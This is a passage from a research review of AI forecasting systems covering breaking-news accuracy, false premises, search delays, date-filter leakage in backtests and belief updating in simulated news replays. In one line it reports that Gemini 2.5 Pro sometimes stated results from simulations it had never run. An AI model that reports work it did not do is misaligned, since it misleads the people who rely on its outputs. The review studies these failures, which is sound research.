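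A comparison on 902 later events helps separate the effects of the two instructions. When the prompt gave the passage priority and didn't ask for a check, the five models tested accepted about 97% of the false passages. When the prompt also asked for a check, they accepted between 79% and 96%. This suggests that giving the passage priority led the models to accept false passages and that the check reduced this, although the wording of the prompts differed in other ways too.

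Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. This prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages. But o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of the false passages about later events, because it had little knowledge of them. The prompt may also be risky for breaking news, since a model that puts its training ahead of a surprising report may deny that Maduro was captured. The prompt lowered o4-mini's accuracy on true passages about later events by only 2.5 percentage points, but Lai and Huang did not choose those events for being hard to believe.

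Outright disbelief seems to be rare when deployed chatbots answer ordinary news questions. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 errors in their February test. In 8.2% of the errors, or about 1% of all answers, the chatbot had overridden what it retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. The share was 21.2% of errors for Gemini 3 Pro, which was still among the most accurate models. Most of the questions concerned figures, places and quotations, which give a model little reason for disbelief, so the rate for something like the Maduro raid could be much higher.

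### How chatbots handle the day's news

The February test is also the most detailed recent audit of chatbots on breaking news, and its main result is encouraging. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, answered 69.0% correctly. On a comparable test in 2022, the best systems scored about 60%.

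The multiple-choice format inflates these scores. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test without answer options on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026).

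Most errors in the February test began with the search. In 38.8% of all errors the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it found an article on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot answered from English sources that put it at 10% to 12%. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. A forecaster following an event in India could therefore read a lot of coverage and still miss the relevant report.

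Chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of real news questions, such as the organization behind a statistic, and gave them to four chatbots. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. Detecting more false premises didn't always mean more correct answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of them but got only 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 detected 59% and got 70% right, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway.

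ChatGPT rejected a true premise in January, and in February a model from the same company accepted most of the false premises it was given. Both results make sense if the models judge a premise largely by how plausible it sounds. The capture of a president sounds invented, but a real statistic attributed to the wrong organization sounds plausible. One question to ChatGPT is weak evidence for a general pattern, but a forecaster that judged premises this way would be slow to accept the biggest news and would readily let small errors through.

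Other audits use entirely false claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

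Part of the increase to 35% came from changes that users wanted. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods. A chatbot that refuses to discuss recent events can't spread a hoax about them, but the same policy would make an AI forecaster useless, because a forecaster has to give a probability however little it knows.

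Every claim in NewsGuard's test is false, so a chatbot that denied all surprising news would get a perfect score. If the report of Maduro's capture had been a hoax, ChatGPT's answer would have been good. Lai and Huang's design, which pairs a true passage with a false one, is better suited to forecasting because it penalizes both rejecting true news and accepting false news.

The same system can both repeat false news and deny true news. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Perplexity repeated false claims 46.67% of the time, ChatGPT 40%, Gemini 16.67% and Claude 10%. Five months later, Perplexity and ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, while Gemini and Claude did not. These are small tests of products that change often, but they don't support the idea that making a system more credulous helps it recognize true news. Finding better sources and weighing them properly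 should reduce both errors.

A more recent experiment, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), run with NewsGuard, had more encouraging results. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not. Such results depend heavily on which falsehoods the testers choose and how long fact-checkers have had to answer them.

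From February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about circulating claims just before publishing each fact check, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

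Models often gave correct answers once a fact check had been published. All those that had been wrong about the aircraft window then got it right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire fake. Full Fact reports the number of errors but not the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. OpenAI objected that the tests used its developer interface rather than ChatGPT, and that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

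The corrections suggest that models can judge a claim well once somebody has checked it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But those summaries largely contain the answer, and nobody has written one in the first hour after an event.

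### Telling news from a hoax in the first hour

A true report and a good hoax can look alike at first. Either may start with a few posts, contradict what the model learned in training, and spread to many websites before a reporter has confirmed anything. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why disbelief can be correct at this stage and how quickly the model should abandon it as evidence comes in.

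Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that foreign troops will capture a particular president on a given morning. It then finds an anonymous post saying that they have. If such a post is 20 times as likely to appear when the event is real as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 20 to 9,999, a probability of only 0.2%. Each further independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by 20 again:

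| Independent reports | Probability that the event is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. Four websites that copy one post add no evidence beyond that post, so the probability should stay at 0.2%. A system that counts them separately will raise it to 94% based on a single rumor.

Copying can be hard to spot. When NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Copilot cited a similar number from AmigoNews.net, an English-language site in a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A forecaster that found both pages would see two outlets from different countries apparently agreeing.

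Better evidence comes from sources that would have reason to contradict a false report. On the morning of the raid, President Trump publicly announced the capture, which made a hoax by a third party much less likely. Venezuelan officials then confirmed it (Republic World, 2026). Their confirmation was stronger evidence than another American statement, because a government has little reason to help its enemy fake the capture of its own president. Physical evidence followed the same day. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) carried a photograph of a Justice Department plane landing in New York State with Maduro on board.

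Photographs were unreliable evidence in the first hours after Nicolás Maduro's capture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined viral images that appeared to show armed guards escorting him across an airfield. A watermark detector showed that Google's AI tools had produced some of them, and the US government had not yet released any official picture of Maduro in custody. PolitiFact identified another fake by comparing it with later, authentic images, in which the agents escorting Maduro were not wearing military fatigues. Because the capture was real, a system needs to judge the event separately from the pictures. If it treated the fakes as proof of a hoax, it would reject a true report, and if it treated them as confirmation, it would accept the report on false evidence.

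A forecaster can also give an intermediate probability, which the chatbots in WIRED's test didn't do. If the evidence justifies 44%, forecasting 44% gives the best expected Brier score. The forecaster can then search for evidence that would best distinguish the two possibilities, such as a statement from the other government, and revise its forecast if it finds any.

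## The delay between an event and an updated forecast

Before a forecast can reflect an event, someone has to publish a report of it, and a search service has to find and index that report. The forecaster then has to start a new run, search, read the results and submit a new probability. Researchers and companies have published timings for only some of these steps.

### From the event to a searchable report

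No one seems to have systematically measured the time between an event and its first report. Researchers often learn when something happened only from the reports themselves. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of prices on Polymarket, dated 208 geopolitical events by their first reports on the web, and so treats this part of the delay as zero.

A professional news feed can deliver an article within minutes of its publication. Opoint's *What is a good delivery latency for news data?* claims an average of under seven minutes across more than 250,000 sources in 135 languages. LexisNexis' *Metabase API Specs* gives about two minutes, but that counts only from when an article enters the company's system and leaves out the time needed to discover it. Both companies sell news feeds, and neither figure comes from an independent test. An average can also hide slow sources, as in Opoint's example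 of a feed that delivers articles from major English-language outlets in under a minute but takes forty minutes for regional or non-English ones.

AI search tools can be hours behind when the news appears as a change to an existing page. In autumn 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the search tools that four companies offer to developers (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked each tool for the current value of public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. They compared the answers with a record of the true values to work out how old each tool's information was. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

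The main cause of the delay is caching. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep a copy of each page they fetch and reuse it for later questions, including other customers' questions. When Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's tool began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while the tools from Anthropic and xAI could keep giving outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's tool had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its answers were still out of date. If a page returned an error the first time, Anthropic's tool didn't try it again during the test, which ran for up to 11 hours. A news site that crashes under heavy traffic could therefore remain unavailable to a forecaster long after it recovers.

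These delays matter most for live blogs, running tallies and official pages that keep the same address while their content changes. A new article at a new address has no old copy to reuse. But the researchers gave each tool the page's address, so their results don't show how long a search takes to discover a new article. There seems to be no figure for that delay in AI search tools.

### Waiting for the next run

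A report can be searchable for hours before a forecaster looks for it. If a system reruns a question every 24 hours, the average wait is 12 hours and the longest is 24. Operators don't appear to publish how often their systems rerun open questions.

An operator can schedule a run for just after an event whose time is known in advance, such as a central bank's decision, but these events tend to be the least surprising. In *Whether Is Not When*, Polymarket prices one day ahead correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions but only 56% of the geopolitical events.

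The right interval also depends on the subject. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) rechecked web pages over a week. It estimated that half the pages found for fast-changing queries change within about 3 hours, and half the pages for moderately changing queries change within about 15 hours. About two thirds of the pages in the moderate group would therefore change between daily runs, though many of the changes would be irrelevant to the question.

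Another option is to start a run whenever relevant news arrives. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) tested a version of this for an assistant's decisions. In one of the paper's invented cases, the assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The restaurant's name isn't in the notice, so a search for that name would miss the announcement.

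Their solution is to have the model write three to eight "watch conditions" when it makes the decision, describing events that would change it. A program then compares each new item with these conditions without calling the model. In a test with 128 decisions, matching news against the text of the decision caught 62% of the items that should have changed one. Adding the watch conditions raised this to 92%, while misleading items rose only from 17 to 20. A forecaster could add a watch condition about the leader's health to the election question, though real news is messier than the short fictional notices in this test.

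### Searching, reading and submitting

The remaining steps probably take minutes. The FutureSearch system that Alexander tried answered in about five minutes. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system made an average of 47 tool calls per question. In a survey in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), prize-winning bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. Neither source gives the time these calls took.

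An automated system should be able to submit a forecast almost instantly, though there seem to be no direct measurements. In the nearest available measurement, Cheng and colleagues' requests to read Polymarket's prices took an average of 171 milliseconds round trip. For a system that runs once a day, the wait for the next run is therefore likely to be the longest part of the delay after the news is published.

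### What a stale forecast costs

In the election example, news of the leader's illness raised the right probability of an early election from 0.16 to 0.46. A forecaster that stays at 0.16 has an expected Brier score that is (0.46 − 0.16)² = 0.09 worse until it updates.

Suppose the report takes 3 hours to become searchable and the forecaster runs every 24 hours. The news can break at any point in that cycle, so the mean delay is 3 + 24/2 = 15 hours. If the question is open for 30 days, or 720 hours, and its score is an average over that time, the delay adds:

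0.09 × 15 / 720 ≈ 0.0019

This is less than a fifth of the 0.0106 that the AIA Forecaster gained from averaging its runs, supervising them and correcting the result. But the added Brier score rises with the square of the jump, so it is about ten times as large for a shock like the capture of Maduro. The table gives the added score for several delays, assuming the whole delay falls within the 30 days.

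| Time to become searchable | Time between runs | Mean delay | Jump from 0.16 to 0.46 | Jump from 0.02 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 3.5 hours | 0.0004 | 0.0045 |
| 3 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours | 0.0019 | 0.0192 |
| 11 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours | 0.0029 | 0.0294 |
| 3 hours | 7 days | 87 hours | 0.0109 | 0.1114 |

One question can have several jumps, but the expected error added by updating late is limited. If a forecaster updates correctly but late, Augenblick and Rabin's result implies that the expected sum of squared changes over the life of the question is at most p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. This is never more than 0.25, so a mean delay of 15 hours on a 30-day question adds at most 0.25 × 15 / 720 = 0.0052 on average, however many times the news changes.

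The monthly average understates the problem for people who need the forecast while news is breaking. Someone who checks the forecast three hours after the illness is reported gets one with the full expected penalty of 0.09. The average also understates the problem for short questions, because a three-hour delay can leave the forecast stale the whole time a 90-minute question is open.

In a trading market, a forecaster that updates its price 15 seconds late can lose as much money as one that updates 15 hours late. Suppose the forecaster has a standing offer to sell 1,000 contracts at 16 cents each, and each contract pays $1 if there is an early election. When the news raises their value to 46 cents, the first trader to read it can buy all 1,000 before the forecaster changes its price, and the forecaster loses an expected $300.

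A forecaster without standing offers can also lose money. If it returns when the market price has risen only to 30 cents and still values the contract at 16 cents, it will consider the contract overpriced and sell, losing an expected 16 cents on each one.

Markets can react to an event within a minute. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied live basketball contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market. When the events of one minute changed a team's estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points, the price moved by about 6.4 points in the same minute and tended to drift further in the same direction over the next several minutes. A forecaster relying on a seven-minute news feed would miss most of that movement. Basketball is an extreme case because traders can watch the game instead of waiting for a report.

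### How delay creates contradictions

If a system reruns all its linked questions at midnight using the same search results, its answers go out of date and get updated together. Contradictions appear when it researches the questions at different hours, because the answers are then based on different news.

Suppose the report of the illness becomes searchable at 20:00, and the system researches the leader's departure at midnight and the election at noon. The departure forecast rises at midnight, but the election forecast stays at 0.16 until noon, so the two conflict for 12 hours.

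Scheduling the two runs closer together shortens the average conflict, but some conflicts can still be long. If the system researches the leader's departure at midnight and the election at 01:00 every day, the forecasts usually conflict for an hour. But if the report becomes searchable at 00:30, the election forecast changes at 01:00 and the departure forecast stays out of date for another 23 hours. When each run repeats every T hours and the two are x hours apart, the average conflict lasts 2x(T − x)/T hours. For a daily cycle, that is 12 hours if the runs are 12 hours apart and about 2 hours if they are one hour apart.

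The problem grows with the number of questions. An operator with 48 linked questions might update one every half hour to spread the load. After any major report, the full set would mix old and new answers for 23.5 hours, even though no question would wait longer than it could with a single nightly batch.

Simultaneous runs can also disagree if they use different search tools. Given the lags that Chen and colleagues measured, a run using Google's tool and another using Anthropic's could start in the same minute and read versions of a live page that are half a day apart. Anthropic's tool returns the time it fetched its copy, so a program can check how old the copy is. The other three tools returned no fetch time in the tests.

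### Comparisons of search providers

Metaculus gave the same forecasting model different search providers to test whether the choice of provider affects accuracy. It reports that no provider was consistently better over three seasons in 2025, and that the top one changed from season to season.

The next season gave a similar result. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven bots that used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups in early 2026. On a scale where 0 is average accuracy, the bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.47 points per question and the one using the news service AskNews scored 3.23. The 95% confidence interval for the Sonar Pro bot ran from −2.04 to 8.99, so the difference is too small to show which was better. The AskNews bot's interval also overlapped with that of a bot that did no research.

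Surveys of bot makers give only weak evidence that using more research sources improves forecasts. Among 39 makers surveyed in fall 2025, prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, compared with 1.00 for the others, and the correlation between the number of sources and the score was 0.42. In the following season's survey, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, the correlation was only 0.19 across 42 bots and wasn't statistically significant. Makers who use more sources may also spend more time and money on the rest of their bots, so even the 0.42 correlation doesn't show that extra sources caused the better scores.

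None of these comparisons measured speed. They didn't record when an event happened, when each provider first returned a report of it, or how old the newest article was when a bot answered. None of the 33 features in the spring survey analysis concerned the age of the news either.

The tournament's design would also make an hour's difference in speed between two providers hard to detect in their scores. Each question was open for 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecast that stood at the close. An extra hour of lag matters only if important news breaks in the one hour that the slower provider misses. If each of the 297 scored questions had one important piece of news at a random hour in a 30-day month, the news would fall in that hour on about 0.4 questions.

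### Backtests with news from the future

Caching can give a live forecaster an old version of a page. In backtests, the page may instead be too new, because date filters let through pages that publishers edited after the forecast date. This can make a system look better informed than it would have been at the time.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 web pages, using Google's date filter to exclude anything after the day the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model graded every page for information from after the cutoff.

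| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article. The article's text contained no later information, but a list of related stories next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

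Checking the date on the page doesn't solve the problem, since one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Leaked pages greatly improved measured accuracy. El Lahib and colleagues gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with leak-free documents and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly indicated the answer, where lower is better. Almost all the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on a typical set, since these questions had the worst leaks.

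Google results for recent questions are less likely to contain later information because the pages have had less time to change. The share with later information fell from about 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 to 27% for those opened in 2025.

A stronger defence is to have a language model inspect everything the forecaster retrieves. Chai and colleagues did this because a single date can't describe a page that keeps changing. For example, search indexes list Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for a stock with an old address and date, but its table extends to the present. With the filter on, five models' scores on 61 past questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may come from lost evidence rather than blocked leaks, because the filter works from the known answer and can also remove a genuine early article that pointed strongly towards it.

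Some leaks get through even careful filters. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter. Of these, 137 (1.37%) still contained a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks were spread at random, a forecaster that read 50 such results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Many of these leaks would be harmless, because the audit counted any later fact, even if it didn't help with the question.

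Researchers can avoid later edits by searching a frozen archive. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used an archive of Reddit discussions and found that retrieval still helped most models, but only on events that Reddit users had discussed beforehand. When the archive held only speculation about an event, retrieval made the forecasts worse.

A backtest on a frozen archive can still make a forecaster seem to respond to news faster than it would in live use. If an article is timestamped 14:00, the backtest may let the forecaster read it at 14:05, even though a live system might not have found it until 17:00 or started its next run until midnight. To reproduce that delay, a researcher would have to withhold each article until a search service could have returned it, and rerun the forecaster only as often as its operator would.

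## How well AI forecasters revise forecasts as evidence arrives

An AI forecaster that has found a report and accepted it as true still has to decide how far to move its forecast. In the election example, news of the leader's illness justified a large revision, but most news justifies a small one or none. Some researchers have tested how well models make these revisions by showing a model one news item and comparing its forecasts before and after. Others have followed agents as they maintained hundreds of forecasts for months.

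### One headline at a time

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EVOLVECAST from 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a news item. The yes-or-no questions came from Metaculus, and each had at least 100 individual forecasts. The researchers used new comments under a question as a sign that news had probably arrived. They then searched Google for articles from the week before the comment and kept the article most similar to the comment.

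Each model forecast the question twice. The first prompt gave the date when the question opened, and the second gave the article's date and headline. The model answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a probability. They compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast between the same two dates.

The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and three had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. All six are far less capable than the models in current forecasting systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

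Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often revised in the right direction but by too little. Their evidence that the direction was often right is weak. The direction of a model's revision (up, down or unchanged) matched the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, and a random choice among the three would match a third of the time. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, with the two larger reasoning models matching the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. Those two tended to answer that the forecast should not change, which fits the claim that they react too little.

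The test can also make a model look less responsive than it is. A model whose estimate rises from 62% to 65% will probably answer 6 both times, while the test counts any change in the crowd's forecast, however small. The model also sees only the headline, while the crowd's revision reflects everything that happened between the two dates. That is eight months of news if a question opened in January and the headline appeared in September.

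Showing the models every headline from the period did not narrow that gap. Agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one. With more headlines, both models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd's forecast had not changed. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference, although a model could have matched the crowd by copying it.

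The evidence on the size of revisions is hard to interpret. The main measure is the average squared difference between the model's revision and the crowd's, which is the same whether the model moves ten points too little or ten too much. The researchers also use a formula to compress the crowd's probability, so that a rise from 60% to 90% counts as 13 points. A model that moved exactly as far as the crowd would therefore seem to overreact.

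The crowd forecast is a reasonable standard for judging a single revision, because the outcome can be misleading. If good news justifies a rise from 10% to 15% and the event then doesn't happen, scoring against the outcome makes the correct revision look like a mistake. But the crowd can be wrong too. Augenblick and Rabin found that individual human forecasts move too much, though averaging many people's forecasts may remove some of the excess. A crowd forecast also changes only as its members return to the question, so a model that reacts correctly within minutes could seem to overreact.

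### Beliefs that harden without new evidence

He and colleagues based their Martingale Score on the martingale property, which rules out revisions that are predictable on average. They fitted a straight line to many revisions:

revision = M × starting belief + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model reinforces its first view. With a score of 0.04, for example, the revision to a belief that starts at 80% is, on average, 2.4 points higher than the revision to one that starts at 20%.

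The researchers applied the score to six models as they reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037 per step. If ten steps each had that effect, and 50% was the neutral point, a belief of 70% would rise to 79%.

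A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the average score across all subjects. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides seemed to work better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 debate setups had a score significantly different from zero.

A model can get a positive Martingale Score because its first forecasts were too close to 50%, rather than because its final ones are too extreme. The AIA Forecaster's correction for this problem, for example, would raise 70% to 81%, so a model that reasoned its way from 70% to 79% might be improving. In these experiments, however, setups with larger Martingale Scores tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, the Brier score was slightly better than that of always answering 50% when the Martingale Score was zero, and worse when it was 0.04.

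The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old, and they received no outside news while they reasoned. Akke and colleagues found the opposite error in five newer models that did receive new data. The models chose simulated laboratory experiments, saw the results and chose again. They changed their beliefs too much at every step, most of all after the first results. This happened whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry behind the task.

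Akke and colleagues also point out that noise in the judge's ratings biases the Martingale Score downwards. If the judge rates a starting belief five points too high, the next revision looks five points too low. High starting beliefs therefore seem to fall and low ones seem to rise. If the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the score drops by about 0.04. This noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden some of the hardening.

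A model's probabilities can change when it answers the same question again, even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

A model may stay too close to its first view while it reasons and still overreact when new data arrive, so these results don't support a single correction for AI forecasters, such as doubling every revision.

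### When the strength of the evidence is known

A model could revise badly because it can't apply Bayes' rule or because it misjudges what the evidence is worth. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested the first possibility using invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told the model the starting probability of each class and exactly how likely each experimental result was for each class, so it didn't have to judge what the evidence was worth. After each experiment, the model gave an updated probability for each class, and the researchers compared its answer with the exact one.

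After several experiments, models that had to answer immediately assigned at least 30 percentage points less probability to the true class than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. When newer models could reason first, their answers were almost exact, and the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

A harder version had no exact formula and required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

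The study also included a guessing game in which the models estimated the likelihoods themselves, by judging how well each answer fitted each animal. The researchers checked whether the final probabilities followed from those judgments. With reasoning, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten answers. This test couldn't show whether the judgments were right.

News reports don't include the likelihoods needed to revise a forecast. In the illness example, raising the probability of the leader's departure from 10% to 60% changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 2. That revision is right only if a report of serious illness is 13.5 times as likely when the leader will leave by March as when the leader will stay. A forecaster has to estimate that ratio from a few comparable cases, the wording of the report and the reliability of the newspaper. If the forecaster uses 13.5 when the ratio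 should be 3, the forecast will be 60% instead of 25%, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Three months of news

In the tests so far, researchers gave the model the relevant evidence, but a working forecaster has to find that evidence and notice which forecasts it affects. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, one day at a time.

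Each agent started with 330 open questions, all of which resolved between 1 January and 28 March. It could search an archive of 7.36 million dated articles from 141 news sources, but only those published up to the simulated date. About 244,000 of the articles arrived during the simulation. Before moving to the next day, the agent could search, write notes and revise any number of forecasts. When a question resolved, the agent saw the answer and its score.

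The questions had no fixed list of answers. For example, one question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, and the agent could name up to five people with a probability for each. The researchers scored each forecast by subtracting its total squared error from 1, so higher is better, unlike with an ordinary Brier score. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, and no forecast scores 0. A forecast that puts all its probability on wrong answers scores between 0 and −1, with lower scores for more concentrated forecasts.

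Goel and colleagues' project page for *FutureSim* shows one forecast that GPT 5.5 made on the Nepal question. It gave 34% to Balendra Shah, who became prime minister, and 18%, 12%, 8% and 5% to four others. The score was:

1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.51

GPT 5.5 did best of the five models tested, and the answer it rated most likely was correct on about 25% of the questions. The score is low partly because the researchers removed questions that models could answer confidently from news published before July 2025. They drew the questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, and also removed those that models still got wrong with full web access after the event.

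The agents differed greatly in how often they revised. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without changing them. After the researchers added encouragement to the prompt, DeepSeek revised almost every forecast and improved substantially from a weak start. Qwen forecast only 37% of the questions, and its score got worse over the three months as it became more confident in its existing answers. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions. With their standard scaffolds, all three open-weight models ended with negative scores, which is worse than if they had made no forecasts.

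The researchers improved the scaffold by adding separate notes for each question, a step for updating those notes at the end of each day, and advice on which questions to check first. All the models that had ended below zero finished above it with the improved scaffold. The original failures therefore reflect the scaffolds as much as the models' ability to weigh evidence.

### Updating in sequence and starting afresh

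The researchers then changed what GPT 5.5 could read and when it had to answer.

| How GPT 5.5 forecast | Correct top answers | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Revised its forecasts as news arrived each day | 24.8% | Above zero |
| Answered each question afresh the day before it resolved | 31.2% | No significant improvement |
| Revised its forecasts with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% | Below zero |

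Starting afresh produced about 21 more correct answers out of 330. This suggests that the agent failed to use news it could have found. It may have stuck too closely to its old forecasts or not revisited some questions in time. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the fresh runs also gave each question the model's full attention.

The advantage of starting afresh is doubtful for probability forecasts. The fresh runs chose the right top answer more often but spread their probabilities badly, so their skill score was no better. An operator who needs one best answer might gain from a fresh run before the deadline, but there is much less reason to replace updating entirely if the operator needs good probabilities.

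Some revisions had nothing to do with news. In the run without new articles, the agent kept raising its confidence although it could find no later evidence, until its score fell below zero. He and colleagues measured a similar hardening within a single piece of reasoning, but here it took place over weeks and in a much newer model.

When the researchers replaced GPT 5.5's own searches with a single query based on the question's title, the fresh runs got about half as many answers right. More reasoning helped, up to a point. With reasoning switched off, GPT 5.5's probabilities became extremely poor, while its choice of top answer worsened less.

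### Bad starting forecasts

An agent that updates well should eventually recover from a bad start. To test this, Goel and colleagues gave every agent the first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model, and ran the simulation with their improved scaffold. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less and Qwen barely improved. None reached a score of zero by the end, although they received feedback from the program that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero. An agent could have reached about zero early by withdrawing its probabilities.

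The researchers interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. But the scaffold's instructions probably contributed, because they told the agent to forecast a question again from scratch only if it found specific new evidence, and to skip the question otherwise. An agent that obeyed would leave a bad forecast unchanged until relevant news appeared, even if the old articles already showed it was wrong.

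Scores rose quickly on the 46 questions where every agent revised its forecast at least once, which fits this explanation. The researchers point out that these questions probably had unusually strong news, since all five agents reacted to it. Even so, the agents seem able to move away from a bad forecast when they return to the question with clear evidence, and much of the failure may come from forecasts they never reopened.

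### What notes add and what they distort

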